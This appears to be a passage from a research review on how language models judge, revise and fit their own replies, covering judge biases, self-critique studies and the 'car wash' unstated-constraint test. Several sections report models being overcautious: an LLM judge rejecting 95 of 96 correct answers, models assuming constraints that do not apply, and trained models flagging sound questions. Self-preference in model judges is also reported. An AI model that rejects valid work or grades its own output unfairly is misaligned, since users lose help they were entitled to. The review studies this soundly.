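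A plausible explanation is that checking catches slips but not misconceptions, because the misconception that produced the answer also influences the check. Phalod does not claim to have proved this, since the two sets of questions differ in other ways. The benefit of checking also depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was slightly larger than Qwen-7B and trained for reasoning, yet its verdicts were worse than its original confidence on both sets. On TruthfulQA, adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens often gave a better signal than asking the model again.

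Current frontier models would probably score higher, but they could have the same problem when they judge fit. A model that has learned that bad news always calls for sympathy will write a condolence and then approve it, and asking it to look again won't reveal the mistake. The misconception could also survive self-critique and revision.

### What sways a judge besides quality

LLM judges also have biases that have little to do with a candidate's quality. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (a 2026 paper on judges that also read images) describes position bias, in which reordering the candidates changes the verdict, and length bias, in which longer text scores higher. Both can distort a model's choice among its own drafts. In the group chat, length bias would favour the detailed severance tip over a one-line joke.

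Another bias is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models or people. Removing the names doesn't solve the problem. Mahbub and Feng report in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that leading models can still recognise their own writing. In an earlier version of that work, they weakened the bias by replacing a few words with synonyms. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling answers as the judge's own or another's can also bias its verdicts in either direction.

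A strong model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is the main reason where researchers can check the answers, as in maths and code. Open-ended answers are harder to check, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to compare answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

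Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and its own answer counted as preferred only if the model chose it both times. The bias is

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is how often the model preferred its own answer, and $\rho_{\text{other}}$ is how often it preferred a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat preferred its own answers in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, so its bias was +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred its own in only 19%, against 42%, for a bias of −0.23. Altogether, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant bias. More capable models were not clearly fairer.

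The study relies on two other models to decide when answers are equally good, and their judgments may also be biased. Three human experts agreed with those judgments on about 80% of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline Yang and colleagues use to remove general style preferences can't remove them completely. A judge that rates numbered lists highly and also writes them will still seem to favour itself, even if it can't tell which answer is its own.

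*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026), a news report on the study, attributes self-preference to familiarity. In this explanation, a model rates text more highly when it assigns that text a high probability, and it usually assigns the highest probability to its own writing. Familiarity may explain LongCat's results, but it would not lead nine models to mark themselves down, so some other factor must outweigh it in those cases.

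Self-preference matters less when a model wrote all the candidates, because there is no other writer's work to underrate. But a preference for familiar text would still matter, because it would favour the most typical draft, which the model was most likely to write anyway. Choosing among drafts would then add little. For example, the model would pick a condolence even for friends who would rather have a joke.

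Yang and colleagues had four models compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choose the answer that won on most of these. This reduced the models' bias by an average of 31.5%, but only relevance has much to do with the situation, and none of the five criteria directly concerns who will read the answer.

### Right answers and fitting replies

Most of these tests score correctness, which doesn't depend on who is asking. The answer to a maths problem is the same for the joking friends and the school parents, so a model can pick perfectly without considering the situation. Picking the most common answer works on these tests for similar reasons. But if eight of a model's ten drafts are condolences, that only shows that the model tends to write condolences, and these friends may want something else.

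The stories come closer to testing whether a model can judge fit because they have no answer key, but Motwani and colleagues measured whether readers liked them, not whether they suited a particular occasion. The word-replacement task used by Rodriguez and colleagues does depend on context, since "let go" can replace "fired" in a sentence about a job but not in one about a gun. But a sentence is a much smaller context than a friendship, and all of it is in the model's input.

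A test of fit could have a model choose from the same four drafts twice, once with the friends' chat history and once with the parents'. The model would pass only if it chose well both times. A model that judges only general quality would choose the same draft each time, so it would fail whenever the groups wanted different replies.

Even a perfect picker may not please everyone. Suppose 60% of the friends would choose the joke and 40% the question about what happened. No single reply can match more than 60% of their preferences, so a model whose picks match 54% is 6 percentage points below the best possible result, rather than 46.

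## Does self-critique improve what a model wrote?

When none of a model's drafts suits the group, the model can try to rewrite one instead of just picking the best. In self-critique, it assesses its own draft and then usually revises it. Suppose the draft for the joking friends is "I am so sorry to hear this. Please know that we are all here for you." To improve it, the model must notice that something is wrong, recognize that the fault is the formal tone and not the offer of support, and fix it. It may add even more sympathy if it misidentifies the fault, or write a joke that hurts if it identifies the fault but fixes it badly.

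### The loop and its arithmetic

The best-known version of the loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does all the work, using different prompts for drafting, feedback and revision. It answers a request $x$ with a draft $y_0$, then in each round $t$ writes feedback $f_t$ and a new draft:

$$f_t = M(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

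Here $M$ is the model. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in its context window so it can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or when the model finds nothing more to change.

Revision can also make a good answer worse. For questions with one right answer, let $a$ be the share the model gets right at first and $b$ the share of those right answers that it then changes. Let $d$ be the share of wrong answers it changes, and $r$ the chance that such a change produces the right answer. Revision then changes accuracy by

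$$\Delta = (1-a)\,d\,r - a\,b$$

A model can be better than chance at spotting its wrong answers and still lower its score by revising. Suppose it gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, then changes 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If a third of its changes to wrong answers succeed, it gains 20 right answers and loses 40, which leaves it with 780. At the same rates, a model that started with more right answers would lose even more by revising, because it would have more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

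### Early gains and what explained them

Madaan and colleagues reported gains on most of their seven tasks. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts, though GPT-4 was also the judge. In one example, a user said they were interested in playing table tennis, and the model first replied with a generic remark about socialising and staying active. It then criticised this reply for showing little understanding of what the user needed, and its revision asked whether they had played before. On school maths, however, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it was mostly failing to notice errors.

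*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) gave the model outside feedback, such as whether its attempt at a task had succeeded. The model wrote a note based on this feedback and read it before trying again. Scores rose by 22 percentage points on simulated household tasks and by up to 11 on programming.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises its answer without tools, test results, an answer key or human feedback. The table gives the percentage of right answers before revision, after two rounds of intrinsic self-correction, and after revision that stopped once the answer matched the answer key.

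| Model and task | First answer | Intrinsic | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key helps mainly because it stops the model from changing right answers, which makes $b$ zero. Even random guessing then looks like self-correction. If a model gets 76% of four-option questions right and picks another option at random whenever the key marks its answer wrong, its score rises to 84%. Without the key, GPT-3.5 did especially badly on common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options were often somewhat relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of them.

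Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-critique came from a poor first prompt. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write a text containing up to 30 given concepts, and the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Similarly, if only the critique prompt in the group chat example mentions that the friends like jokes, a better second draft doesn't show that the model can find fault with its own writing, because the model was also given a new fact to use.

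*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected their mistakes on general tasks using only feedback they were prompted to give themselves. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, had been trained for it at large scale, or were doing one of a few tasks exceptionally well suited to it.

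### People and models revising the same answers

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) compared five models with 10 to 15 non-expert crowd workers per task. Each model and worker answered an item once, then saw it again with an earlier answer and its explanation, and either kept or changed that answer.

Participants did three tasks. They rated how positive 908 film reviews were, from 1 to 10. For 709 maths questions, each with a chosen answer that might be wrong, they picked which of four explanations would lead to that answer. They also answered 250 questions about the timing of events. The table shows results before and after participants revised their own answers. For film ratings, it gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the true rating, so lower is better.

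| | Film ratings (error) | Maths (% right) | Timing (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |

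People improved on all three tasks, and no model did. People also changed fewer answers than the models, but more of their changes helped. The average person started with the worst film ratings, but having more room to improve only partly explains the gains, because the three best people started level with Claude, at 1.60, and improved to 1.21. Even after revision, the average person's film ratings were less accurate than the first attempts of four of the models.

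Tao and colleagues then compared revising with answering again without seeing the first answer, repeating each ten times. On the maths task, four models did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when revising. They conclude that on objective tasks, a model's revision amounts to answering again. They also say that revision never gave a significant improvement, but their own statistics show one on the timing questions, where Claude scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering again.

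On film ratings, revision made all five models significantly less accurate than answering again did. Tao and colleagues call this "distributional flattening" and suggest that a model's first rating captures something particular about a review, while revision moves the rating back towards what the model would typically say. The loss of accuracy is well established, but this explanation is less certain. They show the drift only in the models' written explanations on the maths task, and they accept that a model might instead be staying too close to its earlier text. If revision does flatten replies as well as ratings, it could turn a joke that suits the friends back into an ordinary condolence.

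The study also measured noticing errors and repairing them separately. On the maths task, models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they often noticed errors. On film ratings, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6. When the researchers told the models which maths answers were wrong, DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41% of them and Claude 37%, but Llama and Mistral only 17%. Picking one of the other three options at random would have repaired 33%, so the weaker models also had trouble repairing errors they had been told about.

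Some of the loss in accuracy came from the prompt, which asked the models to agree or disagree with an answer attributed to "another annotator". When the models were instead told to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, they made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. Newer models did no better on the maths task, where revision lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 0.4 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 1.1.

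Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures. A model's first answer $Y_1$ comes from the question $X$, so rereading it adds no information about the right answer $A$:

$$I(A; Y_1 \mid X) = 0$$

This is true, but it limits only a judge who has already worked out everything that follows from the question. The answer to most maths questions follows from the question alone, yet people and models still get it wrong because the working is hard. The people in this study also improved without any outside information.

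### Tasks on which a second look helps

If more thinking can help without new information, revision should work best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In June 2026, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* on puzzles, hard exam questions and word games. One task was satisfiability, in which the model must assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the formula part by part.

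Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on this task. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. The models turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of formulas, compared with up to 13.3% of questions on the other benchmarks. On a reasoning benchmark, revision helped more on subtasks whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). On subtasks that were neither easy to check nor heavy on reasoning, such as recommending a film, revision tended to have no effect or make answers worse.

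Stav and colleagues compared revision only with answering once, which uses less computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone. Huang and colleagues had found this with a related method, in which copies of a model debate one another. When each method used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on school maths, while taking the most common answer scored 88.2%.

The word game Codenames comes closer to testing whether a model can judge fit, because a player must give a one-word clue that leads a partner to some words and away from others. When the models revised their clues, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 1.89 to 2.07, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. But the same model played both partners, so its clues only had to suit a listener exactly like itself. A reply to the group chat has to suit other people,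 and the model has no formula to check it against.

### The same error in someone else's text

How well a model finds errors also depends on whose text it seems to be reading. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1. In the other, the error was at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, and the model could continue from there. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

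$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in its own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without writing working notes first.

The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, since they did so when the errors came from a user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 79.3% of the time, up from 4.5%. Tsui also reduced the blind spot by altering the internal activity that distinguishes a model's own turn from a user's.

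But Tsui planted these errors, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to recognize. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Where an error appears may also matter more than who seems to have made it, because a user's wrong answer calls for a reply, but a model that has just finished its own answer may stop there.

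A practical way to change the framing is to review a text in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this in March on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them under several conditions. The score, out of 100, combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its reported faults that matched a planted error. A fresh session scored 28.6, one review in the original session 27.1, and a second review in that session 21.7.

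Only the difference between the fresh session and the second review is reliable. Song first reported that a fresh session also beat a single ordinary review. He withdrew that claim after finding that the advantage came from one run and excluding another run whose records he could not verify. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the fresh sessions reviewed the Korean texts in English, while the original sessions reviewed them in Korean.

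A fresh session also removes information that a reviewer may need to judge fit. Song's reviewers found 13% of errors about whether something would work in its intended setting when they started in a fresh session, and 18% in a single review in the original session. Song did not test whether this difference was reliable. In the group chat example, a reviewer who sees only the joke will probably object to it. It would be better to give the new session the friends' chat history but not the model's reasons for writing the joke.

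Missing information cannot explain Tsui's main result, because the model had the same facts and knowledge in both versions. If a single word can bring out an ability, failure in one framing does not show that the model lacks it. But unused ability explains only some of the failures. In the study by Tao and colleagues, weaker models could not repair most of their maths errors even after learning which answers were wrong.

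### Outside feedback and training

Outside feedback can help a model judge its answers when it fails to do so alone. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the *Reflexion* method with and without outside tools. On questions that require combining several facts, models averaged 80.8% without revision, 69.5% with *Reflexion* alone, and 88.0% with *Reflexion* and tools. The study also reports large gains without tools. For example, *Self-Refine* raised scores on difficult science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. These questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The lower starting score suggests that revision was partly making up for a poor first prompt.

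Feedback that states a fact is more useful than feedback that only urges care. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) tested both kinds at points in a game where a model had misread evidence it already had. Five sentences of advice to check its work did not improve the model's next step, but a note stating the missed fact did. Over whole games, though, a package that included such notes did not detectably change the average score (19.19 with it, 18.84 without).

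Even after a model's answer has been identified as wrong, the model still has to find out why. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models their wrong answers alongside the right ones and had them write hints for themselves that did not reveal the answer. The hints raised accuracy by an average of only 4.4%, and longer hints tended to help less. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) made errors easier to locate by having models write one complete step at a time. After a wrong answer, the model looked for the first faulty step and started again from the one before it. It was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer if the steps it kept contained no errors.

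This method worked well when an answer key triggered the revision. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to revise, they fixed 10.8% of their wrong answers and made 3.9% of their right ones wrong. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of first answers are right ($10.8 / (10.8 + 3.9)$). The rates are averages over several models, so a stronger model might spoil fewer right answers.

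Training can teach a model to correct itself while writing its first answer. Tsui found that ordinary training examples rarely include words such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer to give and reward polished answers. A small Llama model's blind spot shrank by 76% after training on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long working notes, had almost no blind spot.

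Asking these models for another critique often adds little and can make their answers worse. In *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026), one round of *Self-Refine* lowered o3-mini's average score on five sets of puzzles and maths problems from 73% to 70%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 61%. When the models restated the task and its constraints before revising, they scored 78% and 72%. For the group chat, this would mean writing down who will read the message and what they would welcome before revising the draft. The tasks tested all had definite answers, so it is unknown whether this would help with a social message.

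Self-correction has had some success with one kind of appropriateness, avoiding toxic language. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave a small model general instructions to avoid harmful language. The toxicity of its replies fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. The instructions told the model what kind of fault to look for, and toxic language is a fault in most settings. The stiff condolence would pass such a check because its only fault is that it doesn't suit the friends who will receive it.

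## Do models act on constraints that a request leaves unstated?

An unstated constraint is a requirement that follows from the user's goal but does not appear in the prompt. People often leave out the most important requirement because it seems too obvious to mention, but a model can revise its reply to meet a requirement only if it notices that requirement. In February 2026, a social media user posted an example. He told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car, then asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, even though the car had to be at the car wash.

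### Fifty metres to the car wash

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper. The company sells access to models and tools for adding context to prompts, so it had a commercial interest in showing that models need help. When asked once, 11 models chose driving. When each model was asked ten times, 5 chose it every time and 33 never did. Of the 530 repeated answers, 106 (20%) were right. A survey company then asked about 10,000 people the same question, with two buttons for answering, and 71.5% chose driving.

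Most of the wrong answers discussed fuel and the short distance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash would require the car, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly in the single run, but only by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. It gave the same argument in ten later runs, but concluded each time that the user should walk.

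Sonar's first answer shows that one correct reply proves little. In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) questioned models and people about everyday situations and had already found that some of the models' correct answers rested on the wrong reason. Some of the models' worst mistakes came from picturing the situation wrongly, often in ways that resembled human errors.

### Distance against the need for the car

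To find out what drives the answer, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly a model leans towards each option before it has written anything. For a prompt $x$, they calculated

$$s(x) = \log p(\text{walk} \mid x) - \log p(\text{drive} \mid x)$$

This score is the log-odds of "walk" over "drive". At zero, the two answers are equally likely, and at +2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven open models tested gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" under all six wordings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8.

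Li and colleagues then moved the car wash to 14 different distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance $d$. If it were just one more consideration, the score would follow the coffee score with a roughly constant shift $\delta$:

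$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The second pattern matched the results much better. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, so needing the car did shift it towards driving. But it still recommended walking to a car wash a kilometre away, and did not switch to driving until 2 kilometres, compared with 5 kilometres for coffee. The other models that failed switched between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

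The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. Li and colleagues think it was right for a poor reason, since it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away (+0.9), so a small shift was enough to make it prefer driving. They also stress that the car wash and coffee curves had similar shapes in all seven models, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. A sensible adviser could also be surer about driving 100 kilometres than about driving 50 metres. The advice to walk several hundred metres without the car is much harder to defend.

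Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. In Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording and required models to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of ten runs. The log-odds score measures which answer a model favors before it writes any reasoning, and that reasoning can strengthen or reverse the preference.

### Missing a constraint and imagining one

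A model that always recommended driving would get the car wash question right, but it would also tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one small detail. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in both versions.

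Let $p_A$ be how often a model takes the constraint into account when it applies, and $p_R$ how often it acts as though the constraint applied after the edit has removed it. The model's selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Someone who always or never takes the cautious option scores zero. The table gives results for four of the ten models as percentages, with selectivity in percentage points.

| | Constraint applies ($p_A$) | Constraint removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity |
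|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

(The human figures are flattering, because the same ratings decided which pairs to keep.)

All ten models more often acted on a constraint that didn't apply than missed one that did. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it was too cautious in almost a fifth of its answers to the edited prompts. It would still get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark, which includes only questions where the constraint applies.

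The models still had the most trouble noticing constraints of the car wash type, where something has to be at the destination. They chose correctly on these prompts 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other types, such as when a shop doesn't offer the service. When a user needed new tyres fitted by a shop across the street, the models recommended taking the car only 46% of the time on average.

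Li and colleagues found that an LLM judge was overcautious in the same way. When GPT-5.4 graded answers with a note about the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the constraint no longer applied. Without the note, it graded all 480 answers in the sample correctly. A rule meant for one situation can therefore make a judge reject the right output in another that looks almost identical. A judge told that jokes about job loss are hurtful might well reject the one reply the joking friends would like.

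### Adding facts or writing down the task

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about getting to a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each condition. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. With no further instructions, the model never recommended driving. When the prompt mentioned that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, it recommended driving 6 times (30%). When the prompt instead made the model write down the situation, the task, the action and then the result, it recommended driving 17 times (85%), even though the prompt added no information about the car. With both changes, it recommended driving 19 times (95%).

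Jo attributes most of the improvement to the model writing down the task. The model had described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written "get your car to the car wash", it is unlikely to continue with "walk".

Sonnet had the information that a car wash needs a car. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, Sonnet corrected its answer in 95% of the cases where it had answered without any instructions. But that question nearly reveals the answer, so a neutral "Are you sure?" would have been a fairer test of whether the model could find its own mistake.

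Jo also tested the method only on a question whose right answer is "drive", so it may simply have made Sonnet favour driving. Li and colleagues used their pairs to test three similar prompts, one of which told the model to break the goal into steps, on four other models. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, by 4 percentage points. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the request was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 apply absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, without making it better at noticing real ones.

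Jo's method also became unreliable in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when the prompt contained little besides the method's four steps. When Jo placed the same steps in the prompt of a working product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

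The long prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, and Jo thinks this made the model answer first and reason afterwards. In a separate trial, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by advising the user to drive. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and keep most answers under 60 words, and Jo did not remove these one at a time. Jo also did not try Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so some of its perfect score may be due to the newer model.

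### Spotting a flaw only when asked

Sonnet's quick correction is an example of what Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) call the "know-act gap" in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*. They collected student-written science questions that contained a flaw and gave 1,000 of them to four older models. When prompted only for an answer, GPT-4 pointed out the flaw in 35% of cases and the other three models did so in 10% to 14%. When asked whether the question had a problem that prevented a valid answer, the four models found one in 75% to 95% of cases.

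In one example, a player takes 561 club cards from a deck that contains 543 and then puts 111 back. GPT-4 calculated that the deck now has 93. When asked to check the same question, it identified the problem that nobody can take more cards than the deck contains.

Those percentages probably overstate the real gap. Every question in the test was flawed, so a model that always reported a problem would have scored 100%. Some flaws hardly mattered. One question began with the false claim that quenching and tempering, two ways of treating metal, are the same, then asked about something else that GPT-4 could answer. A helpful expert might briefly correct the claim and answer the question.

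Training can narrow the gap. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own answers and checks, and made it choose whether to answer or check before writing anything else. Without a hint, it then flagged 68% of the flawed questions, up from 11%. But on a test of causal judgment, one model trained this way also responded to about 13% of the sound questions with a diagnosis, the same kind of overcaution that Li and colleagues measured.

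Newer models show a similar gap. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests for help with tasks that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. They surrounded each task with figures that invite a calculation. In July, they reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models did so in fewer than 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the more often models fell for it. (These rates say little about ordinary requests, because the researchers rewrote and selected the tasks until a strong model failed them.)

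Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem but helped anyway in 13.5% of cases, and GLM-5.1 did so in 44.0%. The paper states that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time once it had recognised the problem, but this figure leaves out the cases in which the model recognised the problem and declined. Including them lowers it to 62% at most.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but the misleading details suppress it. For four models, they returned to the cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied, and asked it about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the replies were right. This is good evidence for those cases, but the models had already shown in them that they knew something was wrong. The explanation is less certain for replies with no sign of noticing, which the follow-up did not cover and which made up 31% of Claude Opus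 4.7's total.

### Matching statements to situations

Researchers can also test whether a model knows which statements belong in which situations without asking it for advice. They write two contexts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and two statements, $t_1$ and $t_2$, each of which is plausible in only one of them. If Ana has left her car at home, for example, "Ana has to walk back from work" is plausible, and if she has parked it at the office, "Ana can drive back from work" is. The model passes if

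$$P(t_1 \mid c_1) > P(t_1 \mid c_2) \quad \text{and} \quad P(t_2 \mid c_2) > P(t_2 \mid c_1)$$

Each comparison uses the same statement in different contexts, so a model can't pass just because one statement is more common in text. But the test gives the model the conclusion to assess, whereas in the car wash question the model has to infer by itself that the car must be there.

Even small models are good at thinking up situations. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 200 strange sentences from linguistic datasets and had two models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, invent a context in which each sentence would make sense. People rated the sentences about 3.9 out of 7 for making sense on their own and about 5.3 with the invented contexts. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from 1 to 6 after one model described lightning that made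 the objects in a painting seem to run. Two people judging the same sentence agreed only slightly, but the average increase was similar across all five datasets.

When the two models rated the sentences without context, they gave much lower scores than people did. They could come up with a setting for an odd sentence when asked, but apparently did not do so when judging whether it made sense. People may have had an advantage because they saw contexts for earlier sentences as they worked, which could remind them to imagine one.

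Models can also invent a suitable context more easily than they can recognise the one they are in. A model could describe a group of friends who would enjoy a joke about a lost job, but when it drafts a reply for a group chat, it has to work out whether the people in that chat would enjoy it.

### Whether the question is fair

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* reports that some people blamed the testers for an unclear prompt. For instance, the car might already be at the car wash, or the user might only want to check the prices. The essay *The Car Wash Test* answers this objection with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which let a listener assume that a speaker would have mentioned anything unusual. On that assumption, the car works and is with its owner. The question also presents driving as an option, which would make little sense if the car were somewhere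 else.

The experiments support this answer. Jo's prompt said that the car was in the driveway, which removed the main ambiguity, and Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking 70% of the time. Li and colleagues kept only prompts on which their raters agreed, and models still missed the constraint. Models also gave reasons about petrol and exercise and hardly ever suggested that the car might be elsewhere, which counts against the objection.

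A model could ask what the user meant, but Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thinks this "would get annoying really quickly". He is right about this case under the decision rule for clarifying questions, because one reading is so much more likely than the others that the user's reply would almost never change the best advice.

### How newer models do

The original question is no longer a good test, because models can now draw on published accounts of other models' failures to answer it correctly. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, told the company's magazine that models have learned the question from the internet. In a later run by Opper, one answer recommended driving and cited published results of the test, including which models had passed.

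Results on new questions of the same kind are more encouraging. Li and colleagues ran their pairs on the versions available in July 2026. The five strongest models missed at most 4% of the constraints that applied, but assumed absent ones in 12% to 19% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective than the human raters. Results on the car wash question itself are less encouraging, despite its publicity. In May, the essay *The Carwash Test, Part II* reported that most of the systems its author tried still failed, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

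### Which view predicted this

Models do not inevitably miss unstated physical requirements because they lack bodies, since models with better training make this mistake less often. Claude Opus 4.6 chose driving in all ten of Wunderlich's runs of the car wash question, while 33 other models, which also lack bodies, never did. More than a quarter of people also chose to walk, even though anyone who has been through a car wash remembers sitting in the car. Still, models have particular trouble with things that must be physically present, which fits well with sceptics' prediction that they would miss requirements anyone with a body takes for granted.

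The missing-information view fits these results worst. If it were right, stating the relevant fact should largely solve the problem, yet telling Sonnet that the car was in the driveway corrected only 30% of its answers. Li and colleagues also added a clause stating the constraint, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This raised correct choices by 11 to 16 percentage points for the three models that gained most, and by at most 7 points for the other seven, most of which had little room to improve. The information limit does not apply to the car wash question anyway, because the goal and the two options are enough to determine the answer.

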